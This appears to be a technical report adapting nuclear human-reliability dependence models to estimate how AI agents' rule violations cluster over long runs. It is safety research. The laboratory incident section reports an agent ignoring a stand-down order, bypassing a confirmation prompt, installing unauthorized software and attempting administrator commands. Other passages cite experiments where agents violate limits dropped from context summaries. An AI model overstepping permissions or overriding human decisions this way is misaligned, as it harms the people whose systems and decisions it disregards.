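On the logarithmic scale, two tasks with low dependence would both fail about 4 times in 100,000. The THERP handbook considers this so low that analysts would often underestimate the influence of human error. It also objects that equal quarters make the jump from zero to low dependence too large. For these two tasks, that jump would multiply the joint error probability by 84, compared with 18 under the values the handbook adopts.

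They chose values that gave believable answers for the usual range of error probabilities in nuclear plants. They called these "interim values" and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem of finding a model that was both statistically sound and realistic. According to Yang and Park, the values had no documented technical basis, and analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Researchers have only recently begun to measure a in experiments with operators.

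The formula therefore deserves more trust than the five numbers. It can express any positive dependence between two tasks, since some value of a between 0 and 1 will match any probability of a second failure from p to 1. The five numbers are values that two experts found believable for reactor operators. Someone studying agents can keep the formula and replace the numbers with an estimate of a from logs.

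### When the authors set the model aside

The handbook returns to the Reactor Safety Study's technician, who calibrates three devices in a row, to show when an analyst should not use the levels. He first sets up his test equipment, and Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a faulty setup at 0.01. A faulty setup makes a correct device appear wrong, so he will certainly "correct" the first one. When the second also seems to need a change, he will become suspicious 9 times in 10 and recheck his equipment. If he does not, they assume that he will change the third as well. The probability of three miscalibrations is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001.

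No single level of dependence gives this pattern. The faulty setup makes the first miscalibration certain, but the need for a second adjustment is a clue that something is wrong. Once the technician has ignored that clue, the third miscalibration is certain.

The authors then refine the case by supposing that half of the faulty setups call for small adjustments and half for large ones. A large adjustment is more surprising, so they assume that the technician accepts the first only 10% of the time and a second only 1% of the time. The joint error probability becomes

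0.01 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0005.

Almost all of the probability of miscalibrating all three devices comes from the small adjustments. If the setup is correct, even a 0.01 chance of an independent error on each device gives only a 1 in a million chance of miscalibrating all three.

These conditional probabilities are also judgments, but they describe a specific chain of events that someone could observe. Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to always use the estimate they have most confidence in, which here was a direct estimate.

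An agent is in a similar position if its configuration file labels the production database as a test copy. The label leads it to make the first deletion, and the risk of a second depends on whether it notices signs of the mistake, such as recent customer orders. A developer could give the agent such a file in many trial runs and count how often it stopped after the first deletion. That count would be more useful than a choice between THERP's moderate and high levels of dependence.

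### From single actions to whole failure events

Other methods have also adopted THERP's five levels. SPAR-H, a simplified method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, uses the same levels and calculations. The analyst looks up the level in a table based on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew receives additional cues between them.

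THERP applies the levels between subtasks, such as turning one switch and then another, but SPAR-H applies them between human failure events, each of which groups all the actions that people must perform for a particular system or function. In *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, Boring (2015) points out that this does not follow the model's original intent. He suggests that dependence might even end at the boundary between two events, in which case applying the levels across it could violate the model's assumptions. He does not claim that the practice is wrong or gives invalid probabilities.

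Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, use the same difference to recommend that analysts assume dependence between subtasks and independence between whole failure events, and justify any departure. THERP's treatment of written procedures is a large exception to the default for subtasks. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H* likewise advises against expecting frequent dependence between failure events.

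Whaley and Kelly attribute dependence between events to a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one event to the next. A first failure therefore makes a later one more likely if the operator misunderstood the situation, but not if he understood it and pressed the wrong button. The added risk lasts until new information, perhaps from an alarm, a colleague or a shift change, corrects his understanding. Such information has no effect if he explains it away.

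They illustrate this with an incident at a plant that had shut down for maintenance. A relief valve stuck open and drained about 2,000 gallons of water from the reactor's cooling system. Operators isolated the leak within 17 minutes. The risk analysis considered the possibility that the operators would not notice the loss of water, and that they would then not pump in more within 70 minutes. The same crew would be responsible for both tasks, but Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence between the two failures. By the second task, the falling water level would have disturbed the pumps and set off alarms, and they judged that this would force the crew to reconsider.

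They also warn against misusing a SPAR-H rule that sets dependence to at least moderate for the third error in a series and at least high for the fourth. The rule concerns people who check an operator's work over his shoulder, but some analysts seem to apply it to any third or fourth failure in a sequence. Applying it to an agent's third or fourth violation merely because of its position in the log would be the same mistake.

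An analyst of agents therefore has to choose the unit of analysis before the level of dependence. Three commands that together delete one table are like THERP's subtasks, because a single decision leads to all three. Two deletions ten steps apart are more like separate failure events. By Whaley and Kelly's reasoning, the analyst should then look for a mistaken belief that lasted from the first deletion to the second, such as the belief that the database was a test copy, and assume independence if there was none.

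## What the five-level equations imply over hundreds of steps

THERP's worked examples of dependence involve two or three tasks, whereas an agent's run may have 500 steps. The derivation below, which extends the equations to long runs, is new to this report. It assumes that every step has the same basic probability of a violation, p, and the same degree of dependence, a, on the step before it.

### A run as a two-state chain

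A Markov chain is a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state. Here a step has two possible states, violation and clean. THERP's failure and success equations supply the probabilities of moving between them:

- after a violation, the next step is a violation with probability a + (1 − a)p
- after a clean step, the next step is a violation with probability (1 − a)p.

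Let P be the probability of a violation at some step, when nobody has looked at the earlier steps. The probability at the following step is then

P × [a + (1 − a)p] + (1 − P) × (1 − a)p = aP + (1 − a)p.

If the probability of a violation is p at the first step, it is ap + (1 − a)p = p at the second, and the same holds for every later step. The overall violation rate therefore stays at p whatever the value of a, although dependence makes the violations cluster.

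The same equation shows how quickly the effect of one violation fades. Subtracting p from both sides leaves a(P − p) on the right, so each step multiplies the distance from p by a. If a violation has just occurred, P is 1, and m steps later the probability of another is

p + (1 − p)aᵐ.

With p = 0.001 and high dependence, the probability of a violation is 50% one step after an earlier violation, 25% after two steps, 3.2% after five and 0.2% after ten. Under low dependence, the effect of the earlier violation has almost gone after three steps. These figures apply when the outcomes of the steps in between are unknown. A single step known to be free of violations removes the effect.

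A larger a makes the effect last longer only by producing long unbroken series of violations. For half the effect to remain after 100 steps, a would have to be about 0.993, and an unbroken series would then last 145 steps on average.

### The chance of any violation

A run is free of violations if the first step is clean and every later step follows a clean one without a violation. The chance of at least one violation in n steps is therefore

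1 − (1 − p) × [1 − (1 − a)p]ⁿ⁻¹.

The table gives the results for p = 0.001 and n = 500.

| Level of dependence | Chance of any violation | Expected number of violations | Average number in runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 39.4% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Low | 37.8% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Moderate | 34.9% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| High | 22.2% | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Complete | 0.1% | 0.5 | 500 |

Under high dependence, violations come in series of two on average, so about half as many series produce the same total. Under complete dependence, the first step determines every later step, so one run in 1,000 consists entirely of violations and the rest have none.

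Swain and Guttmann considered the success equations less important than the failure equations. They noted that when the basic probability of success is 0.99 or more, the level of dependence has little effect on the probability of success after a success. This is true of a single step, where high dependence raises a probability of 0.999 only to 0.9995. Over 500 steps, however, the same change raises the chance of completing every step without error from 61% to 78%.

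Clustering also makes the number of violations vary more from run to run. For long runs, the variance of this number is about (1 + a)/(1 − a) times what it would be under independence. For high dependence that factor is three, so a developer would need about three times as many runs to estimate p with the same precision.

### Using only the failure equation

Many analysts never use the success equations. One reason is that they often work from cut sets, which are combinations of failures that together cause the outcome being studied. Whaley and Kelly warn that two human failures in a cut set may have had a success between them, which the cut set leaves out. That success may mark where the operators corrected their understanding, and an analyst has to follow the sequence through the event tree to find it. Yang and Park's proposed revision of THERP also covers only the failure equations.

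If an analyst uses only the failure equation, a violation still makes the next one more likely, but the probability of a violation after a clean step is p instead of (1 − a)p. Each step until the first violation therefore has the same probability p, and the chance of any violation in 500 steps returns to 39.4% at every level of dependence. The expected number of violations now increases with dependence, from 0.50 under independence to 0.53 for low, 0.58 for moderate and 1.0 for high dependence. Under complete dependence it is 107, because every step after the first violation is also a violation.

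Which convention to use depends on how the analyst obtained p. If p is the fraction of steps in long logs that were violations, it already includes the repeats, and using it with the failure equation alone would count them twice. If p comes from tests of isolated steps, or only from steps that followed a clean one, it does not include the repeats, and the success equation would wrongly lower it. A developer with enough logs can avoid the choice by measuring the violation rate separately after clean steps and after violations.

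### A lasting rise in the rate

An agent's first violation might instead change its behavior for the rest of the run. It may leave behind a script that it keeps using, or treat its earlier command as permission. Suppose that the rate is 0.001 until the first violation and 0.01 at every step from then on. The expected number of violations in n steps is

0.01n − 9 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ),

which is about 1.46 for 500 steps. The chance of any violation is still 39.4%, since nothing changes until one has occurred.

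| Model | Chance of any violation in 500 steps | Expected number in 50 steps | Expected number in 500 steps | Expected number in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 39.4% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| High dependence, both equations | 22.2% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| High dependence, failure equation only | 39.4% | 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Lasting rise to 0.01 | 39.4% | 0.06 | 1.46 | 4.3 |

High dependence multiplies the probability of a violation by 500, but mostly for a step or two. The lasting rise multiplies it by only ten, but produces more violations in a 500-step run because it affects more steps. In 50-step tests, the lasting rise produces only slightly more violations than high dependence modeled with both equations, and fewer than high dependence modeled with the failure equation alone. Developers who rely on short tests could therefore underestimate the lasting effect.

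Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) provide some evidence in *SAFETYDRIFT* on how much of an agent's history matters. They ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet through 40 office and technical tasks, producing 357 runs. They assigned each step one of five risk levels, from safe to violated, based on the data the agent had read, the tools it had used and whether its actions could be undone. A Markov chain that used only the present level predicted the next one with 75.3% accuracy. Adding the previous level raised accuracy to 81.6%, and adding the level before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test rejected the assumption that only the present level matters.

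The improvement does not prove that earlier steps influenced later ones. The share of runs with a violation ranged from 3% for debugging code to 100% for research and communication, so a longer history may only have indicated what kind of task the agent was doing. The runs also averaged only about eight steps, too few to show whether an effect lasts for hundreds.

In Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain, unlike the one derived here, a violation is permanent, on the grounds that nobody can "unleak" data. Their chain can therefore be used to estimate when a run will first reach a violation, but not how many more will follow. They also report that every run would eventually end in a violation if it continued indefinitely. This follows from the model's design, since risk accumulates and an agent can never leave the violated state. The two-state chain derived here gives the same result for any p above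 zero unless dependence is complete.

### Why the same assumption can be cautious or optimistic

THERP's equations suit a system that fails only if several safeguards all fail. Each of the database migration's three safeguards fails 1 time in 100. The chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000,000 under independence, about 1 in 28,000 under low dependence, 1 in 4,400 under moderate and 1 in 390 under high. An analyst who assumes too high a level overstates the danger, which is usually the safer mistake.

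Dependence lowers the chance that at least one of the three fails, however, from 3.0% under independence to 2.0% under high dependence. It also lowers the chance that an agent breaks a rule at least once in a run.

If an analyst assumes high dependence for an agent whose violations are independent, the estimated chance of at least one violation in 500 steps will be 22% when the true figure is 39%. When p is an average over whole runs, zero dependence gives the highest estimate of the five levels, so it is the cautious choice for a first violation. Negative dependence, which THERP leaves out, hardly affects this conclusion, because the chance would still round to 39.4% even if a violation were never followed immediately by another.

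### Steps with different probabilities

The proof that dependence adds no violations requires every step to have the same p. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, show that when probabilities differ, THERP's equations can conflict with the laws of probability. In their example, A has a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.04. A and B cannot occur together more often than B occurs, so the probability of B given A is at most 0.04/0.7 = 0.057. THERP's equations exceed this limit, giving 0.088 for low dependence and 0.52 for high dependence.

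They also argue more generally that the equations agree with Bayes' law only when the two events are equally likely. Bayes' law requires the joint probability to be the same whichever event the analyst starts from. Starting from A, THERP's joint probability is P(A) × [a + (1 − a)P(B)]. Starting from B, it is P(B) × [a + (1 − a)P(A)]. The two differ by a × [P(A) − P(B)], which is zero only if the events are independent or have equal probabilities.

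The objection holds if 0.04 is the overall probability of B. If 0.04 is THERP's basic probability, an earlier failure can raise the overall probability above 0.04. With both equations and high dependence, the overall probability of B in the example would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.37. This is mathematically possible, but it contradicts any data showing an overall rate of 0.04.

The limit therefore matters most to an analyst who takes violation rates from an agent's logs. If one kind of command breaks a rule 3 times in 1,000 and the command that follows it does so once in 1,000, at most a third of the first command's violations can be followed by a violation by the second. High dependence would require half, so it is impossible at these rates.

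Herberger and Boring propose a scale of dependence that runs from independence to the highest value the two probabilities allow. High dependence lies halfway along it, intermediate a quarter of the way and low an eighth. In their example, these levels give 0.049, 0.044 and 0.042. They add matching levels of negative dependence, which run down towards the lowest possible value, normally zero for rare events. The scheme removes the contradiction, but its fractions are no better supported by data than THERP's.

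### Dependence that grows with each failure

Under THERP, a fifth failure in a row is no more likely than a second if the tasks have the same p and a. Samanta and Mitra thought this unrealistic for a technician who tests or calibrates several components in turn. They expected each further failure to strengthen the dependence. In their model, after m consecutive failures the probability of another is

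1 − (1 − p)(1 − k)ᵐ,

where k is a dependence factor between 0 and 1. For m = 1 this is THERP's formula with k in place of a. Each additional failure then closes a fraction k of the remaining distance to certainty. With p = 0.01 and k = 0.3, the probability of another failure is 31% after one, 51% after two and 66% after three.

A correct action cancels the dependence, so the probability of failure at the next step returns to p. The chance of no failure in n steps is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ, as it is under a constant rate, and the chance of at least one violation in the 500-step example is still 39.4%.

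Samanta and Mitra estimated k from 111 errors in testing and calibration that US nuclear plants had reported. Of these, 95 affected one channel of equipment, 11 affected two, two affected three, two affected four, and one affected seventeen. The reports did not show how often technicians had done the work correctly, so Samanta and Mitra assumed an error probability of 0.01 and calculated the number of opportunities for error from that. They estimated k to be 0.20 for systems of two units, 0.30 for three and 0.40 for four.

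They concluded that dependence seemed to increase with the number of units, but admitted taking "significant liberties" with scarce data. The increase may partly come from their method. They used the same reports for all three systems, but for the two-unit estimate they left out every error that had affected three or more channels, which makes dependence look weaker.

If a system needs only one of its redundant units to work, the chance that human error disables it, calculated from these estimates, is 2.1 in 1,000 with two units, 1.6 in 1,000 with three and 2.1 in 1,000 with four. The fourth unit appears harmful only because k rises from 0.30 to 0.40. If k stayed at 0.30, the fourth unit would reduce the chance to about 1 in 1,000, still far above the 1 in 100 million that independence would give. Samanta and Mitra advised that making individual errors rarer is often better than adding units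 or trying to weaken the dependence.

Their model was meant for a handful of components, and it gives strange results over a long run. With p = 0.001 and k = 0.3, the probability of another violation approaches 1 so quickly that about 4% of first violations would begin a series that never ends. The model predicts about 6 violations in 500 steps on average, more than 5 of them from these endless series. That could describe an agent that has mistaken the production database for a test copy and writes to it at every step. For an agent that breaks a rule only occasionally, the model has the same weakness as THERP, because after one clean step, earlier violations no longer affect the probability of another.

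## Shared conditions as the cause: indirect dependence and common failure mechanisms

Under indirect dependence, one violation can be a sign of others in the same run without causing them, because they share a cause. For example, a mislabeled configuration file can lead an agent to delete two production tables.

THERP's five levels do not separate indirect from direct dependence, but an appendix to the handbook by R. G. Easterling of Sandia National Laboratories does. The analyst first lists the possible conditions C₁, C₂ and so on, exactly one of which holds while someone performs tasks A and B. A condition might be the operator on duty, the day or the plant. The joint error probability is then the sum, over all conditions, of

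P(Cᵢ) × P(A fails, given Cᵢ) × P(B fails, given Cᵢ and a failure on A).

Direct dependence is how much failing task A changes the probability of failing task B when conditions stay the same. Indirect dependence arises because the probabilities of failing A and B vary with conditions. Easterling allowed analysts to ignore the conditions only if they could reasonably assume there were no common causes. He expected data to be rare, and suggested that rough categories such as good, fair and poor might be enough.

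### Runs that differ from the start

Suppose the violation rate is 1 in 10,000 steps in 90% of runs. In the other 10%, the agent has misread a rule and the rate is 91 in 10,000. The rate stays constant within each run, and no violation affects a later step. The average rate per step is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0091 = 0.001, as in the earlier examples.

Violations will still appear to follow violations in the pooled logs. The misread runs produce 91% of all violations, so the probability of a violation at the step after another violation is

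0.91 × 0.0091 + 0.09 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0083,

about eight times the average. Direct dependence could produce the same figure if all runs were alike and each violation multiplied the odds of another at the next step by a little over eight. The pattern over longer distances is more informative.

| Model (average rate 0.001) | Chance of a violation 1 step after another | Chance 100 steps after another | Chance of any violation in 500 steps |
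|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 39.4% |
| THERP, high dependence | 50% | 0.1% | 22.2% |
| Two types of run | 0.83% | 0.83% | 14.3% |

All three models give an expected 0.5 violations in 500 steps. An analyst who fitted THERP's formula to adjacent steps in the two-type example would get a degree of dependence of only 0.007, below the 0.05 for low dependence. Yet the difference between runs lowers the chance of at least one violation more than high dependence does, because it lasts for the whole run. After one violation, an observer would also need to see about 500 clean steps before the estimated rate fell back to 1 in 1,000, whereas in THERP a single clean step cancels the effect of the violation.

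Short tests are misleading here too. The chance of a violation in 50 steps is 4.1%. Extrapolating from that to 500 steps, assuming a constant rate, gives 34%, but the true chance is 14%.

When violations cluster within runs, analysts have good reason to suspect a shared cause first. Tasks, instructions and files differ between runs, so violation rates almost certainly differ too, whereas an effect of one violation on the next is an additional hypothesis. But analysts can attribute any cluster to a condition that nobody observed, so a shared cause is testable only if they can name the condition.

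### Lag, linger and spilling

In 2015, Boring proposed a framework for simulating accidents as they unfold, with an error probability that changes from moment to moment. In this framework, errors come from performance shaping factors, which are conditions such as stress, time pressure or the quality of instructions. It leaves out direct dependence, so two errors are dependent only because they share such factors.

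Boring uses "lag" for the delay before one of these factors takes effect, as when stress builds up gradually after an alarm, and "linger" for the time the effect continues after the trigger has gone. An operator under stress can therefore succeed at one task and fail at the next because the stress persists. One factor can also affect another, as when a complex task increases workload and stress.

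*Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis* (Ahn, Heo and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a leaking steam generator tube at a South Korean reactor. In their calculation, stress peaks an hour after an action begins and disappears three hours after it ends. Four of the five actions began within the first half hour, so the stress from them overlapped. The fifth began about ten hours into the event, long after that stress had gone. Fatigue followed a separate curve that reset at each shift change.

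Ahn and colleagues took the shape of their stress curve from experiments in biology and assumed some of the durations, so their calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not test it.

An agent's context could produce effects similar to those of stress hormones in people. A misleading file that the agent reads at step 20 may do no harm until the agent starts changing data at step 250, which would be a lag. An error message can remain in the context after the agent has fixed the fault, which would be lingering. A long series of such messages could push the rules out of the context, which would be a form of spilling. Nobody appears to have measured these effects as Boring defines them.

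### The NRC's method: how the first failure changes the context

Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) set out the NRC's method in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*. The analyst takes two human failure events in order of time, with no relevant success between them, and proceeds as follows:

1. **Identify the relationship.** The analyst checks whether the two actions involve the same system or function, the same people, the same place or the same procedure, and whether they occur close together in time. If none of these applies, the failures are independent.
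2. **Screen.** For each relationship, the analyst considers what the first failure might have changed, discards changes that are implausible in this case, and rates the rest as low, medium or high.
3. **Recalculate.** If the analyst needs a more precise answer, he or she estimates the second probability again with the method used for single errors, but with the new context. The first failure may have left less time, added tasks or made the situation less familiar.

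*Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) lists an impact value for each rating in the screening step. The value is 0.3 if the first failure gives the crew a wrong understanding of the system, and 0.05 if it only biases them towards a wrong strategy. An analyst can discard the factor if a second crew or different kinds of signal would correct the misunderstanding. Time pressure has a value of 0.1 if the crew has less than twice the time it needs, and zero if it has more than four times.

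The screening formula combines the second action's own error probability, P₂, with the impact values:

1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) …

For example, suppose that P₂ is 0.01, the crew has a wrong understanding (0.3), and it has two and a half times the time it needs (0.01). The result is 1 − 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.31. With only one impact value, the formula reduces to THERP's, with d in place of a. The advantage over THERP is that each impact value belongs to a specific change, which a designer or trainer could try to prevent. The values come from the NRC's method for single errors, so they are not direct measurements of dependence.

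Kichline and colleagues also warn analysts not to count conditions that would have existed without the first failure. This avoids counting a bad procedure twice when the estimate for each action already includes it. In the two-type example, however, the rule works only if the analyst knows the type of run. Otherwise, the estimate would stay at 0.001 after a violation, when it should rise to 0.0083.

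The method makes one exception for a condition that existed before the first failure. The analyst assumes complete dependence if both actions use the same ambiguous or incorrect procedure, that procedure is the likely reason for the first failure, and nobody has a chance to correct the problem between the two actions.

### What a failure reveals about the conditions

In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) use a Bayesian network to deal with unknown conditions. Such a network links variables by probabilities, so evidence about one changes the estimates for others. They distinguish between what a failure reveals and what it changes. If a crew fails while using a procedure, that is evidence that the procedure is confusing, and that other tasks relying on it are too. The failure may also increase stress or use up time, which makes the next task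 harder.

For the first effect, they update the probability of each condition and then average the probability of the second error over the conditions. The 0.0083 above comes from the same calculation.

In the case study, operators open relief valves by hand after a plant has lost all AC power. The crew communicates the procedure correctly, which is slight evidence of good teamwork and low stress, so the estimated chance of operating the wrong component falls from 4.57 to 4.47 in 10,000.

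Even this small effect is an overestimate. Bayes' rule requires dividing by the probability of correct communication, about 0.987, but Cheng and colleagues divide by 1. With the correction, the probability of poor teamwork falls from 0.438 to 0.436, not to their 0.430. By their figures, observing a miscommunication would change the estimates much more, raising the probability of high stress from 0.33 to 0.79.

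### EPRI's method: one mechanism, one event

In 2025, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) published the final version of a method that starts with the causes human failures share. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*. Under older practice, analysts instead search the finished risk model for combinations of human failures and treat each combination as dependent unless they can justify otherwise. The search can produce tens of thousands of combinations.

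The analyst first groups actions that serve the same safety function or the same support system, such as cooling water. The analyst then writes a narrative for each group that explains how a single failure of understanding could make every action in it fail. If two narratives overlap, the analyst may merge or redraw the groups, because the groups must be independent. Finally, the analyst gives the shared failure its own probability and adds it to the model as one event that makes all the actions in the group fail.

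If the actions' probabilities of a failure in thinking are within about a factor of ten of each other, the analyst can use the lowest as the probability of the shared event. Otherwise, the analyst estimates it with the same method as for the individual actions, counting only causes that could affect them all.

Thornsbury and colleagues analyze seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The probability of a cognitive failure ranges from 0.00014 to 0.027 across the actions, and the product of the seven probabilities is about 3 in a billion billion. The analysts check whether the actions share any of the usual causes of such failures, including missing data, a skipped instruction and deliberate violation. They find no shared cause, because the crew has several alarms and several routes through the procedures.

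The remaining failure mode, which the older EPRI method did not include, is that the crew has the wrong priorities or goals. The operators may be too occupied with another problem to attend to the seals. Thornsbury and colleagues recommend a probability of 5 in 10,000 if there is less than an hour to recover, and 5 in 100,000 if there is more, since extra staff can then arrive and correct the crew. For comparison, taking the lowest individual probability would give 1.4 in 10,000. They leave the choice between the two figures open.

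The real case cited is a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant, in which operators ignored seal cooling. But the recommended probabilities come from earlier guidance and judgment, and the whole estimate in this example depends on one of those probabilities. The model also contains a separate event for unknown causes, which sets a minimum joint probability.

In spring 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method but wanted more documentation of how analysts identify the groups. EPRI (2026) lists two utility-led pilot studies that year.

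### What breaks the dependence

Thornsbury and colleagues name four factors that make failures more independent: a change of crew or shift, a new phase of the response, a different high-level goal, and a success between the two failures. All four make it less likely that the same misunderstanding persists. In the pump example, the analysts exclude one earlier failure because it leads to a reactor shutdown, which they expect to reset the operators' thinking.

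A success between two failures counts against dependence only if it is relevant. In Kichline and colleagues' example of restoring power, work out in the plant may succeed without correcting a mistaken belief in the control room. Similarly, an agent that mistakes the production database for a test copy may correctly leave a log file alone between two deletions without having discovered its mistake.

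Starting a new context or switching to another model might be an agent's equivalent of a crew change, and moving from copying data to checking it would be a new phase. These comparisons are new. Where the shared cause is stored determines whether such a change breaks the dependence between errors.

### An agent that thought it had approval

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that understand a task in general but miss a constraint or exception in the prompt. In long tasks, the omission often affects several later commands. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports a detailed case involving an agent that handled daily operations for a university laboratory.

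The head of the laboratory had considered and rejected a new software tool. One agent told another to "stand down" on the installation, and the other acknowledged the message. Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion. The agent that had been told to stand down presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The head replied "continué", by which he meant "keep talking". The agent took this as approval and began to install the tool.

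The agent's first command stopped at a confirmation prompt, so the agent used an option that skipped the prompt. This installed 107 unauthorized components and overwrote a registry. The agent then installed a package system-wide, tried to set up authentication and, when that failed, attempted a command with administrator rights. The head stopped it about twelve minutes after the discussion began.

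All three kinds of shared cause were present. The reply was ambiguous, and no rule specifically covered installing software. The agent's standing instructions conflicted, since it was supposed to ask first about anything uncertain but also to "be resourceful before asking". Finally, the agent believed, or at least stated, that it had approval.

EPRI's approach would treat the installation attempts as one group, under the narrative that the agent thought it had permission and treated each obstacle as a technical problem. The analyst would estimate the chance that an agent starts on such a course, rather than multiply separate probabilities for the commands. Counting the 107 components as separate violations would be equally misleading, because a single command installed them all.

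The log also shows some direct influence between events. The aborted prompt led to the command that bypassed it, and the failed authentication led to the attempt at administrator rights. In both cases, the agent was reacting to a command that had not worked. Neither case shows that breaking one rule made the agent more willing to break another.

The standing conditions alone were not sufficient, since the agent had worked with equivalent access for about two weeks with no comparable violation in the logs. Cuadros and Maiga distinguish these enabling conditions from the trigger, which was the forwarded thread and the ambiguous reply, but acknowledge that one case cannot establish what caused the agent's actions.

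### What a fresh context or a new instruction would remove

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed a shared condition experimentally. They ran five models on simulated office and technical tasks, with 1,800 runs in total. In some runs, they replaced the agent's history with a summary that left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. They also varied the task's urgency and whether a forbidden action was available.

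Violations were concentrated in runs where the limits were missing and a forbidden action was available. In the main experiment, 55% of those runs had a violation, and in ten further kinds of task, 62% did. When the researchers restored the original limits and repeated the ten tasks, none of the 250 runs had a violation. Summarizing did not lead to violations by itself. In a comparison across four kinds of task, there were no violations when the summaries kept the limits, but 87% of runs had violations when the summaries omitted them.

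This is stronger evidence than a log, because the researchers changed the condition and kept the task and tools the same. But they measured whether a run had any violation, so the results do not show why an agent might commit several. Zero violations in 250 runs is also compatible with a true rate of about 1% per run, which could be too high for a production database.

Their result supports the first row of the table below. The other rows are predictions based on where each cause is stored.

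| Shared cause | Fresh context | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule missing from a summary | Removes the cause if the original rules are loaded again, but not if the agent starts from the same summary | Restating the rule removes it |
| Ambiguous rule | Leaves it in place, though the agent may interpret the rule differently | Removes it if the new wording settles the doubtful case |
| Conflicting goals in the standing instructions | Leaves them in place | Helps if it says which goal has priority and remains in force |
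| Mistaken belief formed during the run | Removes it, unless a handover note repeats it | Removes it if the agent accepts the correction |
| Mistaken belief based on a wrong file | Leaves the file, which the agent may read again | May correct the belief, but leaves the file wrong |

A new instruction can fail. In the laboratory incident, the agent acknowledged the order to stand down but acted against it six hours later. Cuadros and Maiga therefore recommend that software enforce such decisions. A block on installations would have stopped the commands, but the agent might still have believed that it had approval and looked for a way around the block.

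The two-type example shows how much the location of the cause matters. Suppose a developer restarts the agent after its first violation, with 500 steps left. If the cause is in the files, the expected number of further violations is still about 4.1. If the agent misread the rule by chance, and each new context has the same one-in-ten risk of a misreading, the expected number falls to 0.5.

However, the restart also removes the record of the first violation, which might itself have made the next one more likely, so a lower rate after a restart would not prove that a shared belief was responsible. To separate the two explanations, the developer would have to correct only the belief in some runs and remove only the violation from the context in others.

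## Does one error raise the chance of the next in human operators?

Researchers have rarely measured dependence in human operators, although Paglioni and Groth (2024) describe nearly 60 years of reliance on THERP.

Ideally, a researcher would take many people who had failed one task and compare how often they failed the next with the failure rate among people who had succeeded on the first task under the same conditions. But trained operators seldom fail, and few have time for experiments, so the available evidence comes mostly from students on simplified simulators and from reports of plant incidents.

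### Students on a simplified reactor

Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2023), in *Solutions for Enhanced Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Tools and Methodologies*, looked for dependence in data from an Idaho National Laboratory experiment they had designed to compare three kinds of computer-based procedure. Twenty-seven student interns operated a simplified reactor simulator called Rancor. After a training video and three minutes of practice, they had to diagnose a loss of feedwater (the water supply to the steam generators) and shut the reactor down safely. They repeated the scenario up to three times in 20 minutes.

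Rancor logged every action participants took, and the researchers compared the logs with the written procedure. They counted any action the procedure did not prescribe as an error of commission. Of the 606 actions, 130 (about 21%) were errors of commission.

Participants who made an error of commission in Trial 1 were four times as likely as other participants to make one in Trial 2, and six times as likely in Trial 3. Ulrich and colleagues took this as preliminary evidence that an error makes later errors more likely.

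These ratios depend on very few people. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 participants made an error in Trial 1 and 12 did not, and that 10 of the 15 and 2 of the 12 then made an error in Trial 2. The ratio would be four. One more error among the 12 would lower it to 2.7, and one fewer would raise it to eight.

Differences between people could also produce the whole effect. If half the participants had an 80% chance of an error in every trial and the other half had a 5% chance, most of those who made an error in Trial 1 would come from the first group. The chance of an error in Trial 2 would then be 76% for participants who made an error in Trial 1 and 18% for the rest, a ratio of 4.2, even if no error influenced another. The participants also used different kinds of procedure, which may have made some groups more prone to error than others.

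The ratio for Trial 3 fits this explanation slightly better than direct dependence, because the effect of an error would normally fade with time, while a lasting difference between people would produce roughly the same ratio in both later trials. Neither explanation predicts the ratio's increase from four to six, though, and that increase may be due to chance. Some sessions had time for only two trials, so the Trial 3 ratio may be based on a different mix of people.

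Participants may also have carried a misunderstanding from one trial to the next. Two feedwater pumps and one bypass valve accounted for 91 of the 130 errors. A participant who misunderstood how to use a pump could have made the same mistake each time the scenario restarted, which would be indirect dependence.

### No clear link between neighboring steps

Ulrich and colleagues also tested whether success on one step of the procedure predicted performance on the next. Success on a step had a correlation of −0.126 with an error of commission on the next step and −0.054 with an error of omission. Neither correlation was statistically significant. They concluded that an initial error may raise the error rate later without immediately triggering another error.

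However, the lack of significance is weak evidence against THERP. If every step has the same error probability, THERP's equations imply that the correlation between errors on neighboring steps is exactly a. A correlation of 0.126 would be close to the value of a for moderate dependence (0.143), and 0.054 would be close to the value for low dependence (0.05). The comparison is rough, because the researchers related success on one step to a particular type of error on the next. But the results are compatible with low or moderate dependence as well as with none. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,500 independent observations.

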